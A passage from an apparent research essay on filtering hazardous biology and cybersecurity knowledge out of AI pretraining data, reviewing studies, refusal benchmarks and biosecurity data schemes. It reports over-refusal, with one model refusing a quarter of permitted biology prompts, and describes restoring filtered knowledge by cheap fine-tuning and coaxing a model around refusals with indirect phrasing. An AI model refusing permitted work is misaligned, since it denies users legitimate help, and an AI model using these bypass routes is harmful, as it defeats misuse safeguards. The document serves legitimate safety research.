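Widening the filter hardly changed how much biology the model lost, but it cut the ratio for the neighbouring sciences from 0.93 to 0.33. Even the narrow filter did some harm to the model's knowledge of those sciences, because biology articles help a model predict medical ones. The researchers expect a more accurate biology filter to do more of this harm.

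The paper puts the compute penalty for general knowledge at 6% in some places and 5% in others. The last column shows that this penalty comes from SGTM. Filtering had no such penalty, and the filtered models became better at history and geography because the freed training steps went to those subjects.

Final scores alone can mislead, because a method that makes a model worse at everything will also appear to remove biology. The researchers therefore saved each model at intervals during training and plotted its loss on biology against its loss on other text. Among models equally good at general knowledge, those trained with the broad filter knew less biology than those trained with the narrow one. Among models equally good at the neighbouring sciences, the order was reversed. SGTM beat both filters in both comparisons. Which filter is better therefore depends on which users the developer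 has in mind, since the broad filter would disadvantage a doctor but not a historian.

Broad filtering also gave little more protection against fine-tuning than narrow filtering did. The researchers trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 325 steps after narrow filtering and 350 after broad filtering or SGTM. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed only 50. The 350 steps contained 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of the number in the whole Wikipedia dataset, so an attacker would have to repeat much of the missing training.

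These results suggest that once a filter covers a subject, extending it to neighbouring subjects has large drawbacks and little benefit. I would not rely on this too heavily, because "narrow" here meant all of biology, whereas a hazard taxonomy usually aims at a small part of it. The models were also too small to score meaningfully on WMDP, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted encyclopaedia articles. A model of this size probably cannot work out much biology from chemistry and medicine, but a larger one might, which would make the broad filter more useful than it was here. Shilov and colleagues similarly argue that the largest models learn so efficiently that a few missed documents could be enough.

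A second experiment tested a subject that is easy to separate. The researchers trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserved some weights for Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. From those 144 million unlabelled tokens, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. The researchers also found that Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights even when nothing forced it to, which is direct evidence for the absorption effect that GRAM's developers suspected. But Spanish and English share few words, and few candidates for a hazard taxonomy will be as easy to separate.

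### A filter aimed at weapons knowledge

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran the paired test at Anthropic on information about CBRN weapons. They compared six ways of spotting it, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a document broke a set of written rules. They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they used a model's answers to WMDP questions as harmful examples and its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as harmless ones.

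Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on these documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is perfect.) A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over all the training data, so the researchers scanned everything with the small model and, in one version, added Sonnet as a second step. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one, so a developer who tested only the classifiers would have chosen a filter that failed. The researchers suspect it failed because real documents differ from the generated ones and because harm is hard to define in a prompt.

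The small classifier alone worked best. It lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, or a third. Scores for prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

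By the same calculation, EleutherAI's filters removed between 42% and 50% of the above-chance score when the answer options were shown. The two teams used different sets of WMDP questions, so their results are only roughly comparable, but at least half of the above-chance score remained in both experiments.

The Anthropic result also shows a limit of testing on small models. A baseline only 8.7 points above chance has little hazardous knowledge to lose, so the result is weak evidence about a model that has much more. Chen and colleagues did not try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning or by putting it in the prompt, and named both as future work.

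### Wei and O'Brien on whether filtering is worth its price

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained publicly why the company had decided against relying on data filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that filtering, where it works, protects even against jailbreaks and stolen weights. But removing only information directly related to weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do in these fields, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought that going further would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and doubted that the reduction in risk would justify the loss to science. Anthropic preferred classifiers, which it can update as new jailbreaks appear. Wei did not rule out filtering for subjects with few beneficial uses, such as research papers on how to keep control of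 AI systems.

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that this was useful testimony but that Wei had left out what a reader would need to judge it. He asked how far neighbouring knowledge fell for a given reduction in dangerous skill, and whether the filter was a simple list of blocked words or had several stages. He also asked whether the tests resembled a textbook or experts had designed them around practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

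O'Brien also asked what had replaced the filtered documents. EleutherAI had used extra general biology, which by O'Brien's account prevented most of the damage to harmless biology. The Wikipedia experiment, which filled the gap with more text of every remaining kind, gives some support to the concern that the choice of replacement matters. Its model improved at history but became much worse at chemistry and medicine under the broad filter. A trial that replaces virology papers with random web pages may therefore make virology look harder to separate from the rest of biology than it is.

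Wei's account of the small effect of narrow filtering fits the published numbers. Chen and colleagues asked whether filtering does anything, and by that standard removing a third of a modest score is a success. Wei was asking whether the filtered model would be "truly unhelpful" to someone making a weapon, and it kept two-thirds of the score. Much of the apparent conflict between Anthropic's two statements comes from this difference in standard.

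Wei's claim about the harm from broad filtering is harder to check, because Wei gave no figures. The Wikipedia results show that a broad cut can severely damage a model's knowledge of neighbouring sciences, but that filter removed those sciences entirely, which no developer has proposed. EleutherAI's results point the other way. Neither experiment measured a model's usefulness to working scientists, which is what Wei feared losing.

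O'Brien answered that fear with a form of the branching described earlier, in which more than 99% of users would receive the filtered model and registered biologists would receive a copy trained further on the withheld text. O'Brien guessed that the filtered model might remain useful up to about the first year of a doctorate, but no one has tested that guess.

The specialists' version also may not be good enough. Shilov and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model learns a subject less well after pretraining than during it. Their own method had a similar problem. With the biology weights left on, the SGTM model had a compute ratio of only about 0.15 for biology, because so small a part of it had been allowed to learn the subject. Letting biology text change more of the shared weights improved this substantially, and the model still lost most of its biology when the researchers deleted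 the reserved part. A developer should therefore test the version with the subject switched on as carefully as the version without it, because a model that is poor at virology would still hold back a vetted laboratory's research.

How well the two-model plan works also depends on who needs the knowledge. It suits a subject with a few thousand identifiable specialists, such as work on enhanced pathogens, but would work much less well for one that students, doctors and hobbyists all use.

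### Knowledge that a model can look up or work out

Wei expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of material too, but it did not give enough assurance. Even if a filter left no trace of a hazardous subject in the weights, a model with web search could still find the relevant papers and reason from them. To prevent that, the developer would have to monitor what the model reads and writes, or train it not to use what it finds. A developer who could do either reliably would not need the filter.

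Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues answered the same objection when a reader raised it against GRAM. They replied that the developer of a closed model can monitor the documents a user supplies and step in before the model turns them into instructions. They added that a user needs more computing power to make a model work through millions of tokens of virology than to ask a model that already knows the subject.

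I think the first part of that answer is stronger. Filtering can give a monitor more to check, whereas the argument against filtering assumes that monitoring works equally well either way. If a model has memorized a protocol, the monitor can look for misuse only in its answer, but if the model has to look the protocol up, the monitor can also check its search queries and the documents it retrieves. The extra reading is a weaker defence, since a determined attacker may be willing to put up with it.

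None of this helps with open-weight models, where filtering looked most valuable, because the attacker runs the search tool and nobody is monitoring. EleutherAI found that no defence it tested, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. By the autumn of 2026 O'Brien was warning that filtering alone was not enough for open-weight safety and worried that *Deep Ignorance* had been too optimistic. O'Brien had argued in 2025 that a model with a search tool would add little, because an attacker could use the same tool without the model, but now considered this a mistake from the era of chatbots. Agents that run experiments day and night are an enormous help even to someone who knows how to program, and they might give an attacker who can find the papers the same kind of help with them.

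A capable model might also, in principle, work out the missing knowledge from the more general science it kept, as people originally did. Someone could prompt it to do so without mentioning a bomb, by asking for a compact device that releases a great deal of energy very quickly.

How easily a model can work out filtered knowledge probably varies with the subject. Some hazardous knowledge follows from principles that no developer would remove, so a model will soon work it out despite the filter. Other knowledge, such as which mutations let a particular virus infect a new host, comes from laboratory experiments. A model is less likely to recover that by reasoning alone, although good biological prediction tools might help it narrow the possibilities. Measured facts are therefore better candidates for separation than methods of reasoning. Much of cybersecurity is a poor candidate because it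 overlaps so heavily with ordinary programming.

A developer could test whether a subject can be separated by asking its most capable existing model to work out findings published after that model's training data ended. Small models are unsuitable for this test because they reason too poorly to reconstruct anything difficult. If the model can work out the findings from what it already knows, filtering out similar ones will achieve little. The findings need to be of the same kind as those on the proposed list, but they need not be dangerous.

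### What Anthropic's documents say about Claude Opus 4

During the discussion of Wei's statement, one participant asserted that Anthropic had already tried this on a real product, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. According to the participant, the company filtered some CBRN material out of the training data, hoping to keep the model below the threshold for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, but the filter failed to bring it clearly below. These safeguards apply to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or use CBRN weapons. If this account is true, it would be the most valuable evidence available, because every published experiment used a far weaker model.

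Anthropic's documents support the second half of the story but do not confirm the first. In describing the training data, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 mentions only "deduplication and classification", a phrase the company used again for Claude Fable 5 a year later. Shilov and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, cite the Opus 4 card as an example of a leading developer filtering its data, but they do not name any subject that was filtered out.

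Anthropic's descriptions of its safeguards do not establish whether it used data filtering. The plan in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) consists of classifiers, later monitoring, vetted access, payments for reporting jailbreaks, outside threat intelligence and rapid repairs. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) matches the company's measures to each requirement of the deployment standard, and none of those measures is data filtering. Since both documents concern protection at the point of use, the omission is weak evidence that no filter existed.

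Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) explains that models absorb virology and genetic engineering from the papers and books in their training data. It adds that within a year Claude went from scoring below experts on a test of virology troubleshooting to scoring comfortably above them. Any filter on Claude Opus 4 must therefore have let a good deal of virology through.

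Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards, and applied them as a precaution. In one trial, small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had considered the risk acceptable up to 2.8 times, but judged the result too close to that limit. The model also scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks, where a score below 0.5 would have counted as reassuring.

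Claude Opus 4 did not improve on direct questions about bioweapons, however. It beat experts on 17 of 33, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and well short of the 27 that would have caused alarm. The contrast with its improved general skill in virology is only weak evidence that a narrow filter held down its knowledge of weapons, because Anthropic considered the grading of these questions unreliable and published no unfiltered version of the model for comparison. Anthropic also gave the model search tools for its knowledge tests, so the scores combine what the model knew with what it could find.

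That is a sensible way to measure danger, but it doesn't measure well how effective a filter is. To judge whether a proposed subject belongs on a list, a developer needs to run the same tests on models with and without the subject, and to test each model both with and without search.

### A checklist for admitting a subject

A subject that fails these checks may still be dangerous, in which case the developer has to control it after training.

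1. Write the hazard down as tasks that a misuser would need done, and confirm that the unfiltered test model does clearly better than chance on them. If it does not, use a larger model.
2. Train the filtered model and measure it on those tasks. A good score for the classifier is not a substitute. Repeat the comparison at two or more model sizes to see whether the effect lasts.
3. Try a narrower and a broader boundary. Accept the broader one only if the further drop in hazardous skill is worth the further loss in neighbouring fields.
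4. Replace the removed text with harmless text from the same field, then have specialists test the model on work they actually do.
5. Record how much relevant text it takes to restore the skill by fine-tuning, and compare that with what an attacker could collect.
6. Repeat the hazardous tasks with relevant documents and web search. If the gap closes, list the subject for a closed model only where monitoring can use the extra traces, and do not treat removal as sufficient for an open-weight one.
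7. Ask whether a capable existing model can work out comparable findings that it has never seen.
8. If vetted users will get the subject back, test their version against a model that trained on everything from the start.

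## Drawing the biological categories

A developer needs candidate boundaries before it can test them against each other. In biology, a boundary can be drawn by academic field, named organisms, activities or level of severity.

| Boundary drawn by | What it catches | What it misses | Cost to legitimate research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic field | Nearly all text in the field, including hazards that nobody foresaw | Hazards from other fields | Students, doctors and vaccine developers lose ordinary knowledge |
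| Named organism | Text about agents that governments already regulate | Unlisted and new organisms, and methods that work on any organism | Diagnosis, history and outbreak work on the listed agents |
| Function or activity | Hazardous work on any organism | Activities that nobody described, and text with an unclear purpose | Vaccine and drug research that uses the same techniques |
| Severity | Whatever the descriptions of each tier catch | Whatever those descriptions miss | Vetting for the middle tiers, and complete loss of a top tier that the developer drops |

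Severity only ranks hazards. Software can't search for "severe" text, so each tier still needs a description in terms of fields, organisms or activities.

### Fields and organisms

The virology module that Roland and colleagues built with GRAM was based on an academic field. The main attraction of using fields as categories is convenience, since journals, archives and university departments have already sorted much of science this way. Fields can also catch hazards that the people choosing the categories have never heard of, because a hazardous finding about viruses will probably be in a virology paper, which the software will send to the module anyway.

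Removing a virology module also removes ordinary virology, including knowledge that vaccine makers need. It doesn't remove knowledge of anthrax, which is caused by a bacterium, or ricin, which is a plant toxin.

Governments already keep lists of dangerous organisms and revise them from time to time. The United States regulates "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that a laboratory may hold only if it registers with the government. The Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate their export controls, has a list of human and animal pathogens and toxins. A developer who uses these lists gets a boundary that regulators already accept and that software can apply by searching for names.

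But names are a poor guide to what a text contains. A history of smallpox eradication and a farmer's guide to foot-and-mouth disease both name regulated viruses, while a description of a technique that works on any virus may name none. A list also can't include an organism that doesn't exist yet. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus not seen in nature.

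### BioTIER's three sets

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has made the most detailed public attempt to divide biology by activity and severity. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, July 2026) describes a benchmark of 542 questions and requests for testing which biological topics a language model refuses to discuss, and sorts them into three sets.

Catastrophe Avoidance contains 249 prompts on the topics judged narrowest and most dangerous. Its 17 themes include immune escape, large-scale production and the evasion of biosecurity controls. Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) has 149 prompts in 12 themes, such as general pathogen engineering and toxin engineering. Knowledge of these topics could help someone who wants to cause harm, but many scientists need it. Related Biology has 144 prompts in 24 themes, and a model should always answer them. Ten of those themes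 are deliberately close to the boundary and cover subjects such as vaccines, epidemiology and the diplomatic history of biological weapons.

The team first defined the sets, then the themes within each set and the categories within each theme. Fifteen experts with doctorates in fields such as virology, microbiology and biosecurity wrote every prompt by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and entered the benchmark only if the reviewers agreed. The team then used language models to look for gaps in coverage, and the experts wrote more prompts to fill them.

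The experts varied the prompts so that a model couldn't pass just by reacting to alarming words. Some prompts are blunt, and others hide the request inside a research scenario. They range from a single sentence to several paragraphs, and from a novice's question to an expert's. They cover viruses, bacteria, toxins, prions, fungi and parasites, and some name no agent.

Requiring reviewers to agree is sensible for a test, but it favours clear cases. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds involve subjective judgement and that disputable cases may remain. Anyone drawing up a training list will face many more disputable cases, because the software has to categorise every document.

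### Why the organism is only a secondary tag

BioTIER also tags prompts that concern agents on the official US and Australia Group lists. A filter that relied on this tag would catch only 82 of the 249 prompts (33%) in Catastrophe Avoidance, the most dangerous set, compared with 92 of the 149 (62%) in the less dangerous Biomedical DURC set.

These shares partly reflect how the team built the benchmark. It deliberately wrote some prompts without an organism, and it covered more than 60 regulated agents with at least two prompts each. A developer therefore can't use the shares to estimate what fraction of hazardous web pages an organism list would catch. But many prompts lack the tag for good reason. Evading export controls is dangerous whichever organism somebody wants to obtain. Prompts about precursors of mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) also lack the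 tag, since no such organism exists for a government to regulate.

BioTIER can't show how much harmless text an organism list would remove either, because the tag applies only to the two restricted sets.

The tag is still useful for finer control. A developer could give verified researchers access to pathogen engineering in general but withhold material on regulated agents. The tag also connects the categories to existing law, which could help the developer explain its decisions to a regulator.

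### Dropped, put in a module or left in the core

Marshall and colleagues recommend removing Catastrophe Avoidance content from pretraining data and having models refuse questions about it. They make an exception for vetted researchers who need to check what a filtered model still knows. Verified scientists under institutional oversight would have access to Biomedical DURC content, and everyone would have access to Related Biology.

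This advice fits the three destinations that training methods offer. The developer drops text in the top set, uses text in the middle set to train a module, and leaves the rest in the core. Three general examples show how the result differs from a division by field or organism. (Marshall and colleagues classify prompts, so the placement of these documents is my reading of their themes.)

A school textbook's explanation of how vaccination eradicated smallpox is Related Biology and belongs in the core. Dividing by field would put it in the virology module, and most users would lose access to it. A filter for regulated organisms would flag it because it contains the word "smallpox".

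A review article for vaccine developers that compares general approaches to engineering viruses falls under Biomedical DURC and is used to train the module. Dividing by field would also put the article in a module, but the textbook would go there too. Sorting by a list of organisms would leave it in the core unless it discussed a regulated virus.

Finally, the developer drops a document that explains how to get around the checks DNA-synthesis companies run on orders, because it belongs to the top set. An organism list would miss the document if the text named no organism, and a virology module would probably miss it too, since it is hardly about virology. A news article reporting that such checks exist would stay in the core, because Related Biology includes the gene-synthesis industry and its rules. A company's report on a weakness in its own checks is harder to place, because it could help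 an attacker but people who design better checks need it.

I would hesitate to drop everything in Catastrophe Avoidance. Some of its themes, such as getting around the rules on controlled pathogens, have few legitimate uses beyond enforcement. Others are close to daily public health work. Vaccine designers study immune escape to anticipate how a virus will change, and health agencies assess the pandemic potential of new strains. A separate, tightly restricted module for these themes would take more resources to protect, but it would let developers decide later whether to drop them.

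Marshall and colleagues note that gating is weakened by shared credentials, uneven oversight between institutions, and the difficulty of verifying a person's intent as well as their identity. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people may have used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved researchers who wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances dangerous viruses to study them. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic associated significant efforts of this kind with state actors who routinely evade its access controls. An institutional affiliation is therefore weak evidence of good intent when someone requests the most dangerous knowledge in a middle tier.

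### What a refusal test can tell the maker of a training list

BioTIER measures refusals. Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to 52 language models ten times and recorded whether the model supplied the substance of what was requested. Using BioTIER to guide filtering is a proposal, and they did not train a model on data filtered this way.

Turning the prompts into a filter would take much more work. A classifier needs labelled documents, and a few hundred questions look nothing like the papers, forum posts and manuals in training data. Anthropic's researchers suspected a similar mismatch when one of their CBRN filters failed. BioTIER's written descriptions of its themes may be more useful than the prompts, because a developer could give them to a labelling model as definitions and have experts check the labels.

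A question also often reveals a purpose that a document may not. Four themes in Catastrophe Avoidance, covering 67 of the set's 249 prompts, concern improvised equipment, vulnerable targets, evading rules and the location of pathogen stocks. Much of the knowledge behind them comes from ordinary writing on engineering, buildings and regulation, which a developer can't remove without harming the model. Refusals and classifiers suit these themes better because they can depend on what the user asks for.

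The test results do help to find where existing boundaries disagree. The share of restricted prompts that a model refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 10 of the 398 restricted prompts were refused by every model in at least seven of ten attempts, and nine of those came from Catastrophe Avoidance. Developers evidently agree on very little about what to refuse, although some of the models probably had few biological safeguards.

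Most models answered every prompt in one theme of the top set, a theme Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous for safety. Even for each of the four models that refused most reliably, it accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted prompts the model answered. Either developers have overlooked a hazard, or they consider the subject less dangerous than SecureBio's experts do. In either case, a developer should decide how dangerous the subject is before pretraining.

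Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more of the restricted prompts than any other model, but it answered only 76.3% of the permitted ones, while most models answered more than 98%. The permitted prompts that it and Claude Opus 4.7 refused were concentrated in the themes closest to the boundary. A model can refuse more restricted prompts without refusing many more permitted ones. Between spring and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of restricted prompts to 73.5%, while its refusal rate on permitted prompts barely changed.

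### Biosecurity data levels

Language models learn biology mostly from text, but specialised biological models learn from sequences, structures and laboratory measurements. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (February 2026), Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues proposed classifying such data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, each defined by what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
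|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as host range and environmental stability, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical countermeasures, in families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
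| 4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

The levels combine three of the ways to divide biology. The virus family identifies the organism, the trait identifies the function, and the level expresses severity. Using families instead of individual species also includes close relatives that are not on any official list.

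The data levels differ from BioTIER in scope and in how they treat the most dangerous material. All the restricted levels concern viruses, so data on dangerous bacteria and toxins fall into level 0, while BioTIER covers both. BioTIER would remove immune escape from a language model's training data altogether, but the data levels would let approved scientists work with data on it. At the higher levels, they would have to work in a secure computing environment and couldn't copy the data out. The two proposals deal with different kinds of material, but they give developers no agreed answer on whether to exclude immune escape or restrict access to it.

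The levels are not yet precise enough for a filter to apply. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research rules as too vague for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all use the same phrase. They regard the levels as a first draft and want a board of experts to turn them into objective rules that specify virus families, types of data and quantities. A pretraining list needs that kind of detail too, since software can't judge what somebody might reasonably anticipate.

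The ranking also depends on the assumption that data linking a virus's genetic changes to traits such as transmissibility are more dangerous than its sequence alone. The reasoning is that cells and bodies are too complex for a model to predict these traits reliably from genes. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and they say the levels would need revision if models can generalise well from such data.

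Support for the scheme is narrower than some coverage suggested. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but they had endorsed an earlier, more general call for data controls. The version of the proposal in the journal Science, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), presents itself as an expansion of that call.

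The scheme would leave most science unrestricted. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, estimates that it would restrict 1% of data. That figure does not measure the burden on people whose work depends on the restricted data. The scheme would also depart from US guidance for federally funded research, which favours open repositories, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

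Outbreaks make the problem of access urgent. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the proposal to the early days of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which helps only if officials recognise the outbreak and act quickly. A pretraining filter can't be lifted in the same way, because a model trained without data on the relevant family would first need further training on it.

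### Removing viruses from a protein model

Protein databases record which organism each sequence came from, so organism categories are much easier to apply to them than to text. Developers of open-weight biological models already filter by organism. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify publishing their weights.

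In October 2026, AISI and its collaborators published a direct test, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 learns by predicting hidden amino acids in the chain. Using a database of about 50 million sequences, they compared models trained on unfiltered data with models trained on data filtered in four different ways.

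| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families with at least one human host | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families with at least one eukaryotic host | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

At the largest model size, the study trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest filters. It also marked proteins from human-infecting viruses on the official US and Australia Group lists, but used these proteins only for testing. It therefore doesn't show what a filter based on those lists would do.

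Filtering made every model worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins but barely changed its predictions for other proteins. The researchers also had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein, then compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. In the 3-billion-parameter model, removing all viruses lowered the average correlation on 31 viral datasets by 0.124, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest model sizes, the filtered model improved 36% as much as the unfiltered model on viral proteins and 99% as much on other proteins.

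The loss in predicting amino acids was concentrated in human-infecting viruses that are not on the official lists. Most of it came from one family, the Retroviridae, which includes HIV. This family accounted for about 77.5% of the loss in the largest model when the researchers removed all viruses. The unfiltered models were best at this family, so performance on it had the most room to fall. On the mutation task, it was the only family with a clear decline, and performance on the family that includes influenza barely changed.

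The study shows that an average over all viruses can hide the lack of any effect on the family a developer is worried about, so each family on a list needs its own test. It does not show that the official lists name the wrong viruses, because it measures which viruses the models know well rather than which ones are dangerous.

When the researchers removed only some virus families from the 650-million-parameter model, it lost little of its performance on the others. If a developer leaves a dangerous family off the list, the model will therefore still learn it almost as well, however many related families the developer removes.

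A broad boundary did far less damage here than in the Wikipedia experiment, where removing neighbouring sciences badly harmed the model's knowledge of them. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest and caused about 1.6 times the loss of performance on viral proteins. Performance on non-viral proteins stayed nearly the same. Viral sequences seem to contribute very little to what protein models learn about other proteins. But vaccine designers need these models for viral proteins, so the loss of performance that protects against misuse also hinders their work.

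### Eighty dollars to restore what the filter removed

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed. The 3-billion-parameter model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart at predicting viral proteins after 12 to 20 hours on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, which costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring its ability to rank mutations took less computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

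These prices exclude the work of finding and preparing the sequences, but the omission matters little here because most of the sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning attack on EleutherAI's filtered language models used about $50 of computing, though its text was expensive to assemble. Computing was cheap in both cases, so the protection depended mainly on how hard the missing data were to obtain.

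Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins restored some of its lost ability, closing 63% of its original gap in ranking viral mutations. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

The study's limits affect how far a list's author can rely on it. The researchers trained each model only once and used a single design, which is weaker on viruses than some other protein models. They also stopped training well before the original ESM-2 did, while the effect of filtering was still growing. They measured predictions about proteins, and nobody yet has a way to convert a change in those scores into a change in the risk of harm.

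The results are mixed for the data levels. They support the idea that a model needs data on a particular virus family to become good at that family, so controlling the data could limit what models learn. This support is not entirely independent, because Maiwald and fellow researcher Oliver Crook also helped write the data-levels proposal. But the unfiltered models, trained only on sequences, became better at ranking viral mutations as they grew, which is a reason to doubt that plain sequences always belong near the bottom of the scale. The proposal also covers only newly created data, so it would not remove the public sequences that made recovery possible with so few resources.

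A developer of a protein model can therefore filter by a broad list of whole virus families, as long as vaccine researchers have another model to use. If the weights will be public, the developer also needs controls on the model or the data. For text, I would instead start from activities, use severity to decide whether to drop or gate material, and add organism names where a developer wants tighter limits on particular agents.

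## Drawing the cybersecurity categories

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of measured facts, so a developer can look for the documents that contain them. Computer attacks depend more on skill. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, and then build an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Both jobs consist largely of reading, writing and debugging code, which developers want a coding assistant to do well.

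### Offensive skill comes with coding skill

Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model "reads and reasons about code the way a human researcher would". For example, it looked at past repairs and searched for similar mistakes that nobody had fixed, as any careful programmer does after fixing a bug.

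Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which are even harder to tie to a body of security text. These bugs occur when software breaks the unwritten rules it is supposed to follow, and they rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. A filter could remove this ability only by removing the model's understanding of what code is meant to do.

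The system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, contains the most direct evidence of entanglement. Anthropic did not deliberately train this model on cybersecurity tasks and thinks its skill probably comes from general improvement. ExploitBench tests whether models can build exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits over repeated attempts, while the older Opus 4.8 produced 2. Leaving out security exercises evidently did not prevent the model from acquiring the skill. The comparison can't show what removing security text from pretraining would do, since the system card mentions no such removal.

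Security exercises belong to a later stage, in which developers train a model on tasks instead of documents. The model writes a program, runs it, sees which tests fail and tries again, and the training rewards success. A model can learn debugging and persistence this way, and there is no text for a filter to label. If a developer switches off a cyber module during this stage, the core may acquire the skill that the module was supposed to hold. Roland and colleagues did not test GRAM with this kind of training.

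Building exploits may be easier to separate than finding flaws, because two models of similar general ability can find flaws at similar rates but differ a good deal in exploitation. Opus 5 matches Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's less restricted model, on many general tests. When both searched open-source software for flaws, Opus 5 caused at least a crash in 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5 in 80%. But Mythos 5 turned 13 of its discoveries into complete exploits and Opus 5 only 4. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131.

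Anthropic does not explain the gap, and it may depend on the task. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged it about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly secured ones. Still, these results give a developer more reason to try a boundary around exploitation than one around flaw-finding.

### Where the categories could come from

| Source of the categories | Text it would remove | What an ordinary coding assistant would lose |
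|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Academic work on security, networking and operating systems | Theory behind encryption, protocols and file systems |
| Catalogue of software weaknesses | Explanations of common coding mistakes and their repair | Help with avoiding and fixing those mistakes |
| Catalogue of attacker techniques | Incident reports, detection guides and some administration manuals | Help with permissions, scripts, logs and remote access |
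| Activity | Text about finding flaws, exploiting them or defending against them, depending on which the developer lists | Code review if flaw-finding is listed, and mainly professional security testing if only exploitation is |

GRAM's researchers trained their cyber module on research papers and kept ordinary code in the core, and they do not report searching that code for exploits or attack tools. A model without this module might explain a published encryption scheme badly but still be good at finding bugs in a program. Roland and colleagues also found that deleting a module mainly made a small number of specialised words harder to predict. This is a good sign that the papers were separated well, but it is little evidence about programming skill, which may not depend on any particular vocabulary.

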